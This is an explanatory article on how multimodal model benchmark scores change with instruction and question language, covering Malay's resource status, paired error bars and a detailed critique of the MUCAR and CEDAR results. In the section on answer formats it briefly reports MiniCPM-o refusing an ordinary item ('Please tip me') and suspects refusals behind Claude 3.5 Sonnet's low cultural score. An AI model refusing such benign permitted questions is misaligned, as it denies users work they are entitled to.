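# How multimodal model scores change with language: English, Chinese, Malay and other low-resource languages

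## What a language gap is and how it is measured

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, speech or video as input as well as text. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A model's accuracy often changes when researchers give it the same test in Chinese or Malay instead of English. The *language gap* is the accuracy in one language minus the accuracy in another, in percentage points. A model that scores 60% in English and 55% in Malay has a gap of 5 points.

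Subtracting a model's score in one language from its score in another is easy, but the result can be hard to interpret. "The same test in Malay" can mean different things depending on which parts of the test were translated, and a 5-point gap on a few hundred questions may be due to chance.

### Where language enters a question

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, describe the usual build of a multimodal model. An encoder turns the image into numerical features. A connector converts those features into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the converted image together with the user's text and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

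$$P(w \mid V, T) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, V, T)$$

$V$ is the image, $T$ is the text of the question, and $w_{<t}$ is the text the model has already generated. All three can contain language.

An invented item shows how. (An item is one test question with its image, its answer options and its correct answer.) The image is a photograph of a shop door in Malaysia with a sign reading TUTUP HARI JUMAAT, "closed on Fridays". With it the model receives this text:

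> Pilih terus pilihan yang betul. *(Directly choose the correct option.)*
> Kedai ini tutup pada hari apa? *(On which day is this shop closed?)*
> A. Isnin  B. Rabu  C. Jumaat  D. Ahad *(Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday)*
> Answer:

The first line is the instruction, which stays the same for every item in a test, and its language is the *prompt language*. The wording comes from the Malay instructions in *MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ambiguous sentences and images. The next two lines are the question and its options, and their language is the *question language*. The last line sets the answer format. In MUCAR the label in that line stays in English even when everything around it is Malay, so instructions described as Malay can include some English.

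The sign requires the model to read text inside an image, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Fu and colleagues listed multilingual text among OCR's weak points in 2024. The sign also complicates translation. In the Malay version, a model can match the letters JUMAAT on the door to the letters of option C without understanding either. If the question and options are translated into English but the sign stays in Malay, the model has to know that *Jumaat* means Friday, so the English version of this item may well be harder.

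Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning need not be in the language of the question. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Tears or Cheers?* that models may use English as a hidden intermediate step whatever language they receive. This is a guess, because they inferred it from accuracy figures and did not examine the models' internal workings, but it would explain why English instructions sometimes help with questions in other languages.

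The last step is *answer extraction*, in which a program reads the chosen option out of the reply. Suppose the program looks for "Answer: C" and the model writes "Jawapan: C", using the Malay word for answer. A strict program marks this wrong, even though the model read the sign and picked the right day. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) had problems with extraction in *P-MMEVAL*, a text-only benchmark in ten languages, even after adding a fixed answer format to some of their instructions. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored slightly worse with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion (27.3 against 28.0, averaged over the more specialised tasks). They attributed this mainly to both models following instructions poorly, which made extraction fail more often and the scores less stable. For models below 7 billion parameters, asking for step-by-step reasoning made extraction fail much more often, so the researchers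 told those models to answer directly.

Speech models have a similar weak point. Users of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, can set the language or let the model detect it. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares the two options on a Malay benchmark that includes 91 mostly English clips. With the language set to Malay, Whisper large-v3 transcribed 57 of them in Malay, and these clips accounted for 46% of its errors. With automatic detection, it transcribed 9 of the same 91 clips in Malay.

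### Four ways to change the language

Dai and colleagues write an image item as $(I, N_l, Q_l, \rho_l)$, where $I$ is the image, $N_l$ a short narrative, $Q_l$ the question, $\rho_l$ the instructions and $l$ the language. The notation is useful because the main experimental designs differ in which of the three text parts they vary the language of.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in score reflects |
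|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-language ablation | The instructions | Image, question, options, correct answer | The language of the instructions |
| Parallel benchmark | Question and options, sometimes the instructions too | The content, usually the image and the correct answer | The language gap, plus any translation faults |
| Natively written benchmark | Everything, including the content | At most the format and the subject | Language and difficulty, mixed together |
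| Crossed design | Instructions and question, independently | The content, if the items are parallel | Each effect separately, and whether matching them helps |

For the shop item, a *prompt-language ablation* replaces the first line with its English equivalent and leaves the Malay question unchanged. Zhang and colleagues define the same contrast for text. Their "EN" setting puts English instructions before a question in the target language, and their "Native" setting uses the target language for both. Apart from chance, any difference in scores must come from the instructions. The design does not measure how well the model handles Malay questions, since the questions are in Malay in both conditions. A clumsy phrase in the translated instructions also affects every item, so adding more items will not average out its effect.

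A *parallel benchmark*, which has the same items in every language, is the natural tool for measuring a language gap. But unless the translations are reviewed, its scores reflect translation quality as well as the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their missing items and professional translators review the output. The reviewers changed between 3.75% of the items (French logic questions) and 82.5% (Japanese commonsense questions). Some changes only adapted vocabulary to local usage, but mistranslated names and inconsistent terms were among the most frequent errors.

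Parallel benchmarks also differ in whether the instructions are translated along with the questions. Zhang and colleagues keep the instructions in English for most tasks, so the gaps on those tasks come from the question language alone. When researchers translate both, the gap combines the effects of question language and instruction language, so the "Chinese scores" in two papers can measure different things even when both use parallel items.

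The correct answer can also differ between languages, even when the inputs are parallel. Dai and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages which emotion a scene would evoke, and kept scenes where the answers were likely to differ. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers but may look tranquil or festive to others. A lower score in Chinese on such a test could reflect weaker Chinese, a poorer grasp of Chinese mourning customs, or both.

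A *natively written benchmark* avoids translation altogether, because its items were separate in each language from the start. Poh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MalayMMLU*, collected 24,213 multiple-choice questions that Malaysian teachers had uploaded to a school learning platform. One describes children saving their holiday gift money and asks for the proverb that fits. The right choice is *sikit-sikit lama-lama jadi bukit*, "little by little it becomes a hill"; the wrong ones, put literally into English, are about sugar cane and an eel returning to the mud. Hardly anyone would write that question for an English test, which is a good reason to have it in a Malay one. But it leaves nothing to subtract. The name comes from MMLU, a well-known English test of school and university subjects, and a model's MMLU score minus its MalayMMLU score mixes language with curriculum and difficulty.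 (MalayMMLU is also text-only. Poh and colleagues discarded every question with an image, although some of the models they tested could take images.)

The *crossed design* tests every combination of instruction language and question language. With two languages, the shop item has four versions: Malay instructions with a Malay question, English with English, and the two mixtures. Unlike either of the simpler designs, it can show whether a model does better when the instructions and question are in the same language. Dai and colleagues used this design to test two models, Gemma3-27B-It and Qwen3-VL-8B. Because the correct answers in their question sets vary by language, only half of the comparisons are clean. Changing the instructions while keeping the question set fixed isolates the effect of the prompt language, but moving from the Japanese question set to the Arabic one under the same instructions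 also changes the answer key.

### Malay, and what "low-resource" means

The number of Malay speakers depends on how Malay is defined. Ethnologue's *msa ISO 639* entry classes it as a macrolanguage, a single code that covers several individual languages, including Indonesian. By this broad definition, Malay has close to 300 million speakers, including second-language speakers. Poh and colleagues use the name for the official language of Malaysia and give a figure of over 30 million. Benchmarks that list "Malay" and "Indonesian" separately use the narrow definition.

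Malay today mostly uses the Latin alphabet. An Arabic-based script, Jawi, is still used, but Poh and colleagues removed questions containing it. Unlike a comparison between English and Chinese, a comparison between English and Malay therefore keeps the alphabet constant, which matters for items like the shop sign.

Malay and Indonesian are mutually intelligible and share roughly 90% of their vocabulary, by the estimate Poh and colleagues cite. The shop item gives a fair idea of how much they differ. Its four options would read *Senin, Rabu, Jumat, Minggu* in Indonesian. One is identical to the Malay, two are spelled differently and one is a different word. Some other words have the same form in both languages but different meanings. A model trained on a lot of Indonesian can probably handle a good deal of Malay as a result, so its Malay score is a poor guide to how much Malay it trained on.

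Malay text is scarce on the web for a language with so many speakers. Poh and colleagues estimate that Malay makes up about 0.1% of web content, compared with about 1% for Indonesian and about 50% for English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives more recent figures for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, which is 41.06% English, 4.99% Chinese and 1.10% Indonesian. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its share of web text. *M-GATE* places Tagalog in its lowest resource tier, although the language has roughly 80 million speakers, because so much of the Philippine internet is in English.

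When researchers call Malay *low-resource*, they usually mean that little text, speech or captioned imagery is available for training and testing, however many people speak the language. The term has no agreed definition, though. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticises the field for never setting a threshold, in speakers or in data, and cites papers that apply the term to Chinese and Arabic. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) closely examines 150 papers on such languages. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but the papers disagreed about which data (labelled examples, raw text or benchmarks), and others cited a shortage of software tools, experts or money. Several described languages with millions of speakers, such as Quechua, as low-resource.

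So whether Malay counts as low-resource depends on the kind of data. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, which is about speech recognition, states that Malay "is not a language with little to train on". Poh and colleagues had web text and test questions in mind, so both can be right. A paper that explains a low Malay score by calling Malay low-resource should name the kind of data presumed to be missing.

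### Telling a gap from chance

Suppose a parallel benchmark has 500 items and a model takes it in English and in Malay, with these results:

| | Right in Malay | Wrong in Malay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong in English | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

If a model's accuracy on 500 questions is 60% in English and 55% in Malay, the gap is 5 points. A different 500 questions of the same kind could give a different gap. The standard error estimates how far the measured gap would typically fall from the true one because of which questions were chosen. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, and the true gap plausibly lies within it. If the interval includes zero, chance could account for the measured gap.

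Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two formulas for comparing two models, and they work equally well for one model in two languages. The *unpaired* formula needs only the two accuracies. Each has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 2.19 points for English and 2.22 for Malay, and they combine as

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{2.19^2 + 2.22^2} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

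The interval runs from −1.1 to 11.1 points. It includes zero.

The *paired* formula uses the fact that both scores come from the same items. Give each item +1 if the model got it right only in English, −1 if only in Malay, and 0 otherwise. The average of these 500 numbers is the gap, $(60-35)/500 = 0.05$, and their variance is $95/500 - 0.05^2 = 0.1875$. Then

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{0.1875/500} \approx 0.019, \text{ or } 1.9 \text{ points}$$

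With the paired analysis, the interval for the same data runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points and excludes zero. Only this analysis shows a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains pairing with an analogy to school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap. Similarly, hard items tend to be hard in both languages, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison.

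How much pairing helps depends on the overlap between the two sets of correct answers, and the averages do not reveal the overlap. Take the same 60% and 55%, but let the model be right only in English on 135 items and only in Malay on 110. The gap is still 5 points. The paired standard error is now 3.1, no better than the unpaired one, and the interval includes zero again. A results table would print the same two numbers in both cases. (How often the model gives the same answer in two languages, right or wrong, is a separate quantity called cross-lingual consistency.)

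That is the problem with most published tables, which give one average per language. To run the paired test a reader needs the item-by-item results, or at least the 60 and the 35. Miller points out a cheap substitute, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

In the first example the correlation is about 0.62, and putting it into the formula gives the same 1.9 points. If papers reported this correlation for each comparison, readers could calculate the paired error themselves. Without it they can only use the unpaired error, which is usually too large for parallel items. Natively written tests have no matching items to pair.

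Translating a test into more languages adds less evidence than writing the same number of new questions. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, which are 250 problems translated into ten languages. Miller groups the ten versions of each problem into a cluster and, using real model results, finds a standard error of 1.62 points for the overall score. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent would give 0.86.

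The paired interval also rests on assumptions that can fail. Some of the 95 items where English and Malay disagree would disagree without any change of language, because a model that picks its words partly at random can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang separates this prediction noise from the noise that comes from which questions are in the test, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, 8 for a paired test, and 2 to 4 for a paired test with averaging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check that compares two samples from the same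 model under the same conditions. For a language study, that would mean running the English test twice and measuring the difference between the two runs.

The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the worked example, the 1.9 points would be between 3.2 and 4.8, and even the paired interval would include zero.

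Standard errors do not account for scoring faults that always shift results in the same direction. Suppose 10 of the 60 items marked wrong in Malay were correct replies of "Jawapan: C" that the extraction program missed. Counting these 10 replies out of 500 as correct raises Malay accuracy to 57% and narrows the gap to 3 points. The paired interval becomes −0.6 to 6.6, so the gap is no longer statistically significant.

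## MUCAR: English, Chinese and Malay instructions for the same questions

MUCAR is a benchmark of 1,278 items in English, Chinese and Malay. Most items pair an ambiguous sentence with an image that makes its meaning clear. Wang and colleagues released it in June 2025 and tested 19 multimodal models on it with English instructions. As a prompt-language ablation, they reran four of the models with the instructions in Chinese and in Malay.

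The four models scored lower with Chinese or Malay instructions than with English ones in 15 of 16 comparisons. Most of the questions in the "Malay" runs were in English or Chinese, so the scores provide little evidence of how well the models handle Malay questions.

### Sentences that need a picture

One Malay item gives the sentence *Pasukan itu angkat bendera putih* ("the team raised a white flag") and asks what *angkat bendera putih* refers to. Option A is admitting defeat, and option B is physically raising a white flag. In one version, the image shows paintball players behind sandbags, one of them holding a white flag, and the correct answer is A. In the other, a person holds up a white flag in an open field, and the correct answer is B. The sentence, question and options are identical in both versions, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right.

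Wang and colleagues sort the items into seven categories, including the following six. *Polysemy* covers words and phrases with related meanings, such as "white flag", and *homonymy* covers words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank". *Grammar* items have more than one possible sentence structure. *Semantics* items include "the chicken is ready to eat", which can mean that the chicken is about to eat or that it is ready to be eaten. In *specialised* and *cultural* items, the meaning depends on who is reading and where. For example, 666 is praise in Chinese internet slang and the number of the beast in Christian tradition. A picture of the Forbidden City indicates the first meaning, and a picture of Notre-Dame indicates the second.

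The seventh category, *dual-ambiguity*, pairs an ambiguous sentence with an ambiguous image, and each clarifies the other. In one example, a man says that he and his wife met a couple on the boat, and the image shows an older and a younger pair. Which woman is his wife depends on his age, which the text gives, and on whether the image shows a riverbank or a ship's deck. The ablation excludes this category.

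| Category | English | Chinese | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemy | 64 | 63 | 52 |
| Homonymy | 176 | 42 | 32 |
| Grammar | 72 | 64 | 78 |
| Semantics | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Specialised | 60 | 26 | 8 |
| Cultural | 66 | 24 | 0 |
| Dual-ambiguity | 126 | 126 | 120 |
| Stated total | 582 | 364 | 332 |

(The Chinese column actually adds up to 369.)

MUCAR is a natively written benchmark, so its ambiguities arise in each sentence's original language. Wang and colleagues took most of the sentences from the internet and made up the rest. The Chinese item 我家热得快炸了 can mean "my home is so hot it's about to explode". The middle three characters are also the name of a common immersion heater, so the sentence can instead mean that the heater has blown up. No English sentence has both meanings. The Malay grammar item *Saya beli nasi lemak sambal sotong* can mean that the speaker bought coconut rice topped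 with squid in chilli paste, or that they bought the rice and the squid as separate dishes. Some items, such as *Dia nampak pencuri di bank*, "he saw a thief at the bank", are just as ambiguous in English, but MUCAR contains no matched English version of its Malay items.

### Two ways to count a correct answer

Wang and colleagues group the items that belong together, usually in twos, and report two scores. *Query-wise accuracy* is the ordinary share of items a model gets right. *Pair-wise accuracy* is the share of groups in which it gets every item right. Let $c_{g,i}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ of group $g$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ items in $G$ groups,

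$$\text{query-wise} = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{i} c_{g,i}}{N} \qquad \text{pair-wise} = \frac{\sum_{g}\prod_{i} c_{g,i}}{G}$$ The product is zero as soon as one answer in the group is wrong.

Two models' answers to the white-flag items show the difference. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

| Model | Paintball (correct: A) | Open field (correct: B) | Items right | Group right? |
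|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | A | A | 1 of 2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reasoning | A | B | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| InternVL2.5-8B, direct | B | A | 0 of 2 | No |
| InternVL2.5-8B, with reasoning | A | A | 1 of 2 | No |

Qwen's direct answers earn half the query-wise credit although they give no sign that it used the image. (Its reasoning isn't entirely reassuring either. For the open field it picked B and added that people usually raise a white flag to show strength or spirit at a celebration.)

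*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026), an English benchmark of the same skill, calculates the scores expected from guessing. With two options and two images per sentence, random choice gets 50% of items and 25% of sentences right. A model that always prefers the same reading also gets 50% of items right, but no sentences. Deepseek-VL-Tiny, one of the smaller models tested on MUCAR, showed a similar pattern, with 45% of polysemy items right but no polysemy groups. Like MUCAR, *MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) matches each ambiguous text with two images that call for different answers.

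### What the ablation changed

The English instructions tell the model that it will receive an image and should use it to answer the question with a letter from A to E and no other words. The Chinese and Malay versions are direct translations. Wang and colleagues gave these instructions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ (a compressed version of a slightly larger model), LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-o 2.6.

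As far as the paper shows, the items stayed the same when the instruction language changed. The scores show that the runs with Chinese instructions used the full benchmark, although the paper's phrase "the language set to Chinese" could mean that they used only the Chinese items. Under Chinese instructions, Qwen got 42.46% of the polysemy items right, which is 76 out of 179, the number of polysemy items in all three languages combined. No whole number of correct answers out of the 63 Chinese polysemy items gives that percentage. The scores in the other categories also fit the full benchmark, and the categories total 907 items in every run. Translating all the questions along with the instructions would have destroyed many of the ambiguities, and Wang and colleagues don't mention doing it.

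They ran each test with and without what they call confusing options. They never define the term, but it presumably means extra wrong answers beyond the possible readings of the sentence. These are the results with confusing options, in per cent:

| Model | Query-wise: English | Chinese | Malay | Pair-wise: English | Chinese | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.72 | 47.74 | 47.63 | 20.73 | 17.77 | 19.13 |
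| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 60.20 | 58.10 | 53.58 | 30.98 | 28.25 | 22.32 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.84 | 47.63 | 50.72 | 34.62 | 14.35 | 18.45 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57.44 | 51.38 | 53.69 | 26.42 | 22.78 | 26.20 |

Every model scored best with English instructions, but the size of the drop in other languages varied a lot. Switching to Chinese lowered InternVL's score by 2 points and LLaVA's by 16. The drop can also differ between the two metrics. With Malay instructions, MiniCPM-o lost almost 4 points query-wise but only 0.2 pair-wise, which is a single group out of 439.

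The table below shows the results without confusing options. Wang and colleagues' overall English scores for this setting include the dual-ambiguity items, which would make the comparison unfair, so the English column here is the sum of the other six categories. For InternVL and LLaVA, these sums match the figures in the paper's text.

| Model (query-wise, without confusing options) | English | Chinese | Malay |
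|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.21 | 53.91 | 59.98 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 67.03 | 65.82 | 65.27 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 61.30 | 52.26 | 51.60 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 64.50 | 60.75 | 62.29 |

Here Qwen did 6 points better with Malay instructions than with Chinese ones, and slightly better than with English. Across the two tables, Chinese and Malay instructions each scored higher than the other in four of the eight comparisons, though one of the Chinese wins is by a single item (Qwen with confusing options, 433 against 432). So the ablation doesn't support ranking English first, Chinese second and Malay last, the order one might expect from the amount of web text in each language.

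Chinese also never came first, which is a little surprising because all four models use language models from Chinese developers. Wang and colleagues' list of components shows that three use one from Alibaba's Qwen family and InternVL uses InternLM. When there were confusing options, Chinese instructions affected Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision very differently (3 points and 16 points, respectively), although both have a Qwen language model. A likely reason is the later training that teaches a model to answer questions about images, but the ablation can't confirm that.

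### Why this is not a test of Malay questions

The main problem is that the items are in different languages. Without the dual-ambiguity category, MUCAR has 456 English items, 238 Chinese and 212 Malay. So when a model received Malay instructions, the question that followed was in Malay less than a quarter of the time and in English about half the time. Wang and colleagues don't split the results by the language of the item, so readers can't tell whether the models lost points on the Malay questions, the English ones or both.

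The cultural category has no Malay questions, so they cannot explain its lower scores under Malay instructions. With confusing options, all four models scored between 3.5 and 14 points lower on this category under Malay instructions than under English ones.

The mixture also gives English instructions a possible advantage that has nothing to do with English. Suppose a model does better when the instructions and the question are in the same language, and gains $m$ points whenever they are. English instructions match the question in about 50% of the items, and Malay instructions in about 23%. Even if the three languages were otherwise equal, English instructions would come out ahead by

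$$(0.50 - 0.23)\,m = 0.27\,m$$

To explain Qwen's 3-point drop under Malay instructions this way, $m$ would have to be about 11 points. It would have to be 14 for MiniCPM-o's drop, 25 for InternVL's and 49 for LLaVA's. The last figure is implausibly large, so something else about the Malay instructions must have lowered LLaVA's score. For Qwen and MiniCPM-o, matching could account for a good part of the loss.

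If matching the instruction language to the question language matters, Malay instructions should do less harm in categories with many Malay questions. The semantics and cultural categories allow a rough check, since each has about 85 items and half of the semantics items are Malay, while none of the cultural items are. With confusing options, Malay instructions lowered the four models' scores by an average of between 8 and 9 points in both categories. That is no sign of a matching effect, though a moderate one could easily go unnoticed with so few items. Comparing scores for each combination of instruction language and question language would settle the matter, and Wang and colleagues could do this by sorting the answers they already have, since each item's language is known.

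Even sorted results would not show that Malay questions are harder for a model than English ones. English has 176 homonymy items, 39% of its total in the ablation, while Malay has 32, or 15%, and relatively more grammar and semantics items. A model that is good at homonymy, such as telling a riverbank from a savings bank, would look better in English for that reason alone. Items also differ within a category, because deciding whether squid in chilli paste came on the same plate is a different task from deciding which bank someone is walking to. Sorted results could show how a model does on the same Malay questions under Malay and English instructions, which is the kind of comparison an ablation is good for.

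### One translation and one answer format

Each language has only one version of the instructions, so if a model does worse with the Malay version, the cause could be the language or just this wording. The Malay text asks the model to *pilih terus* the right option, meaning to choose it directly. But *terus* can also mean "keep on", and someone reading the phrase as Indonesian might well take it as "keep choosing", since the usual Indonesian word for "directly" would be *langsung*.

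A model might read *pilih terus* the Indonesian way. *Thank You, Stingray* (2025) tested language models, using text only, on words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, including Indonesian and Malay pairs. The models tended to favour the language with more resources. MUCAR has a small hint of the same tendency. In its reasoning about the paintball picture, Qwen wrote "that" as *bahwa*, the Indonesian spelling, instead of the Malay *bahawa*. None of this shows that *pilih terus* caused any errors, but it is a reason to test three or four Malay versions by different translators, and as many rewordings of the English, before calling a difference an effect of language.

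Changing the instructions can change scores even when the language stays the same. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain the ambiguity, then list the evidence in the image, before answering. Its query-wise accuracy on MUCAR rose from 53.91% to 66.78%, a bigger change than any in the ablation except LLaVA's. Asking it to reason step by step raised query-wise accuracy to 56.41% but lowered pair-wise accuracy from 32.35% to 28.57%. Both prompts change what the model has to do, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewording, but they are a reason not to assume that wording is a minor detail.

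The Chinese and Malay instructions use the English label "Answer:", so the same extraction program can read the replies in all three languages if a model copies the label. Qwen copied it in the white-flag example, where it reasoned in Malay or Indonesian and then ended with "Answer: A". But a model that writes "Jawapan" instead may lose the point for that question because of the extraction problem described earlier.

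Wang and colleagues don't report how many replies were unreadable, so we can't tell how often this happened. Some replies seem to have gone wrong for reasons other than misreading the picture. The researchers note that MiniCPM-o is not very good at following instructions, and on an item with the sentence "Please tip me", it refused to help with either image. On the cultural items without confusing options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 6% right, when guessing between the two readings would give about 50%. Refusals or badly formatted answers are a more likely cause of such a low score than misunderstanding, and both could become more or less frequent when the instructions change language.

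The same worry applies to a check that Wang and colleagues made on the benchmark itself. They removed the ambiguous sentence but kept the image, the question and all the options, including the confusing ones. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 63.84% to 0.66%, or 6 items out of 907. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the sentence is essential, and it probably is, but guessing among five options should give about 20%. One of the confusing options may have been something like "cannot tell", a sensible choice without the sentence, or the replies may no longer have fitted the format. The first explanation would be harmless, but the second would mean that LLaVA's score depends heavily on how it formats its replies, and LLaVA also has the largest drops under Chinese and Malay instructions.

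LLaVA's English baseline is also odd. Adding confusing options should make the test harder, and it lowered the other three models' English scores by about 7 or 8 points, but LLaVA's rose by 2.5 points to 63.84%. If that score is slightly too high by chance, LLaVA's drops of 16 and 13 points from it are slightly too large as well. Without confusing options, the drops are 9 and 10 points, which are still large and leave LLaVA at about 52% in both Chinese and Malay. The paper's examples in this setting have two options each, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and LLaVA's pair-wise scores of 23% and 21% are below the 25% expected from guessing.

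### Error bars and totals

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 907 items and scores around 50 to 60%, the unpaired method gives a margin of about 4.6 points on a difference between two runs. Four of the eight drops with confusing options exceed that margin: both of LLaVA's, InternVL's under Malay instructions and MiniCPM-o's under Chinese instructions. The other four are within the margin and could be due to chance.

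The unpaired method is probably too cautious here, since a prompt-language ablation uses identical items, which makes the paired method ideal. Qwen's 3-point drop under Chinese instructions is a net loss of 27 correct answers. That loss would be statistically significant only if Qwen went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on fewer than about 190 items in all. The paper doesn't report how many items changed.

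Reporting the uncertainty in scores takes little space. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (2025), which studies whether images help a system translate ambiguous speech, had only 40 items for each type of ambiguity, but it still gives an interval for each score (in one case, 72.5%, with an interval from 57.2 to 83.9). It also compares conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two conditions disagree.

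MUCAR's item counts also have small inconsistencies. The text gives 906 items for the six categories in the ablation, but the table of categories adds up to 911 and the percentages fit 907. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from one wrong table entry, the 24 Chinese cultural items. If that number is 19, the Chinese column adds up to the stated 364, the six categories add up to 906, and the cultural total becomes 85, which fits the cultural scores. The remaining difference of one item seems to be in the specialised category, where the table lists 94 items but the scores fit 95. These inconsistencies change the ablation results by no more than a fraction of a point.

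A few errors matter more to anyone who uses the detailed results. LLaVA's polysemy score under Malay instructions without confusing options appears as 20.28%, which would be a large drop, but the overall score is consistent only with 50.28%. In the same setting, Qwen's and InternVL's category scores fit a different sorting of the 907 items, with 339 under polysemy instead of 179, so they are not comparable with category scores from the runs with confusing options. In the main comparison of all 19 models, GPT-4V's and GPT-4o's scores with confusing options fit 1,157 items, while those of the four ablation models fit 1,279. InternVL's large lead over GPT-4o in that setting (57.31% against 44.51%) is therefore not based on exactly the same questions.

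One of the few Malay items printed in full contains an error. For the second picture of the thief at the bank, the printed correct answer is B, yet the paper marks two answers of B as wrong and one answer of A as right, so either the key or the marking is mistaken. It also isn't obvious why the picture, which shows someone in a hood running down a street, would tell a viewer where the witness was standing. Five annotators checked one another's items, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many of them read Malay. They also report a clear gap between the models and human performance without giving a human score. That score would have helped to show whether the Malay items are as clear to Malay speakers as the English ones are to English speakers.

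### Newer models

Wang and colleagues presented MUCAR at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. The paper's September revision has the same ablation figures as the first version, so the results still rest on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from 2024 and early 2025. Models have since improved considerably at this kind of task, at least in English. On LaViSA, the two-metric test by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right reading for 88.9% of the images and got every image right for 77.7% of the sentences. The open Qwen3-VL-32B reached 81.9% and 64.3%. LaViSA uses different sentences and pictures from MUCAR, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a model that scores 78% on the stricter metric is clearly using the image. A drop under Malay instructions would be easier to interpret for such a model than for LLaVA, which had little room to fall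 before reaching chance.

Later work on ambiguity has also varied the language of the instructions, though not with Malay. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) tests whether models can recognise if an instruction about an image is ambiguous, using 480 Japanese items, half of them ambiguous. Its multilingual models, including Qwen3-VL, received the task prompts in both Japanese and English.

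## Changing the instruction language in other image, text and speech tests

MUCAR mixed questions in three languages, so its scores don't show how English instructions affect Malay or Chinese questions in particular. Five other tests keep Malay and Chinese questions separate. In most of them, models scored higher with English instructions than with instructions in the language of the questions, usually by about two points or less. Some differences were far larger, up to 85 points in one speech test. These larger differences seem to come mainly from how models give their answers, not from how well they understand the questions.

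### CEDAR: main effects and interactions

Dai and colleagues used the emotion benchmark CEDAR for their crossed design. It has 400 image items and 1,166 text items in each of seven languages, and the model must choose one of 14 emotions for each item. In tests of Gemma3-27B-It and Qwen3-VL-8B, English instructions gave the best results overall, and matching the instruction language to the question language did not reliably help. On the Japanese image items, Gemma scored 30.46% with Japanese instructions, 39.30% with Arabic ones and 44.14% with English ones.

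Changing the instruction language greatly changes the apparent gap between English and Japanese. When the instructions were in the same language as the questions, Gemma scored 48.37% on the English image items, almost 18 points higher than on the Japanese ones. When both question sets had English instructions, the gap was only about 4 points. The matched scores alone make Gemma look much worse at Japanese questions than it is.

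None of the three Japanese scores matches a whole number of correct answers out of 400, so the totals probably leave out some replies that the scoring program could not read. The largest totals that fit the scores are 394 for Japanese instructions, 374 for Arabic and 367 for English. If the missing replies counted as wrong, the scores would fall to 30.0%, 36.8% and 40.5%. English instructions would still lead Japanese ones by 10.5 points, more than the unpaired margin of about 7 points for 400 items.

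A grid like this one can separate two kinds of effect. A *main effect* of the instruction language is the average difference it makes across all the question sets. An *interaction* is a difference that depends on which questions the instructions go with, such as a bonus for matching. Statisticians write the score for prompt language $p$ and question language $q$ as

$$y_{pq} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_q + \gamma_{pq}$$

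Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid, $\alpha_p$ is the main effect of the instructions, $\beta_q$ is the main effect of the question set and $\gamma_{pq}$ is the interaction, which is whatever the other three terms leave unexplained. An invented example with two languages shows how to read it:

| | English questions | Japanese questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 50 | 44 | 47 |
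| Japanese instructions | 30 | 32 | 31 |

English instructions lead by 16 points on average, which is the main effect. The lead is 20 points on English questions and 12 on Japanese ones, whereas it would be the same on both if there were no interaction. The two matched cells, where the instruction and question are in the same language, average 41, and the two mixed cells average 37. Matching therefore adds 4 points on average, even though Japanese questions still score much higher with English instructions.

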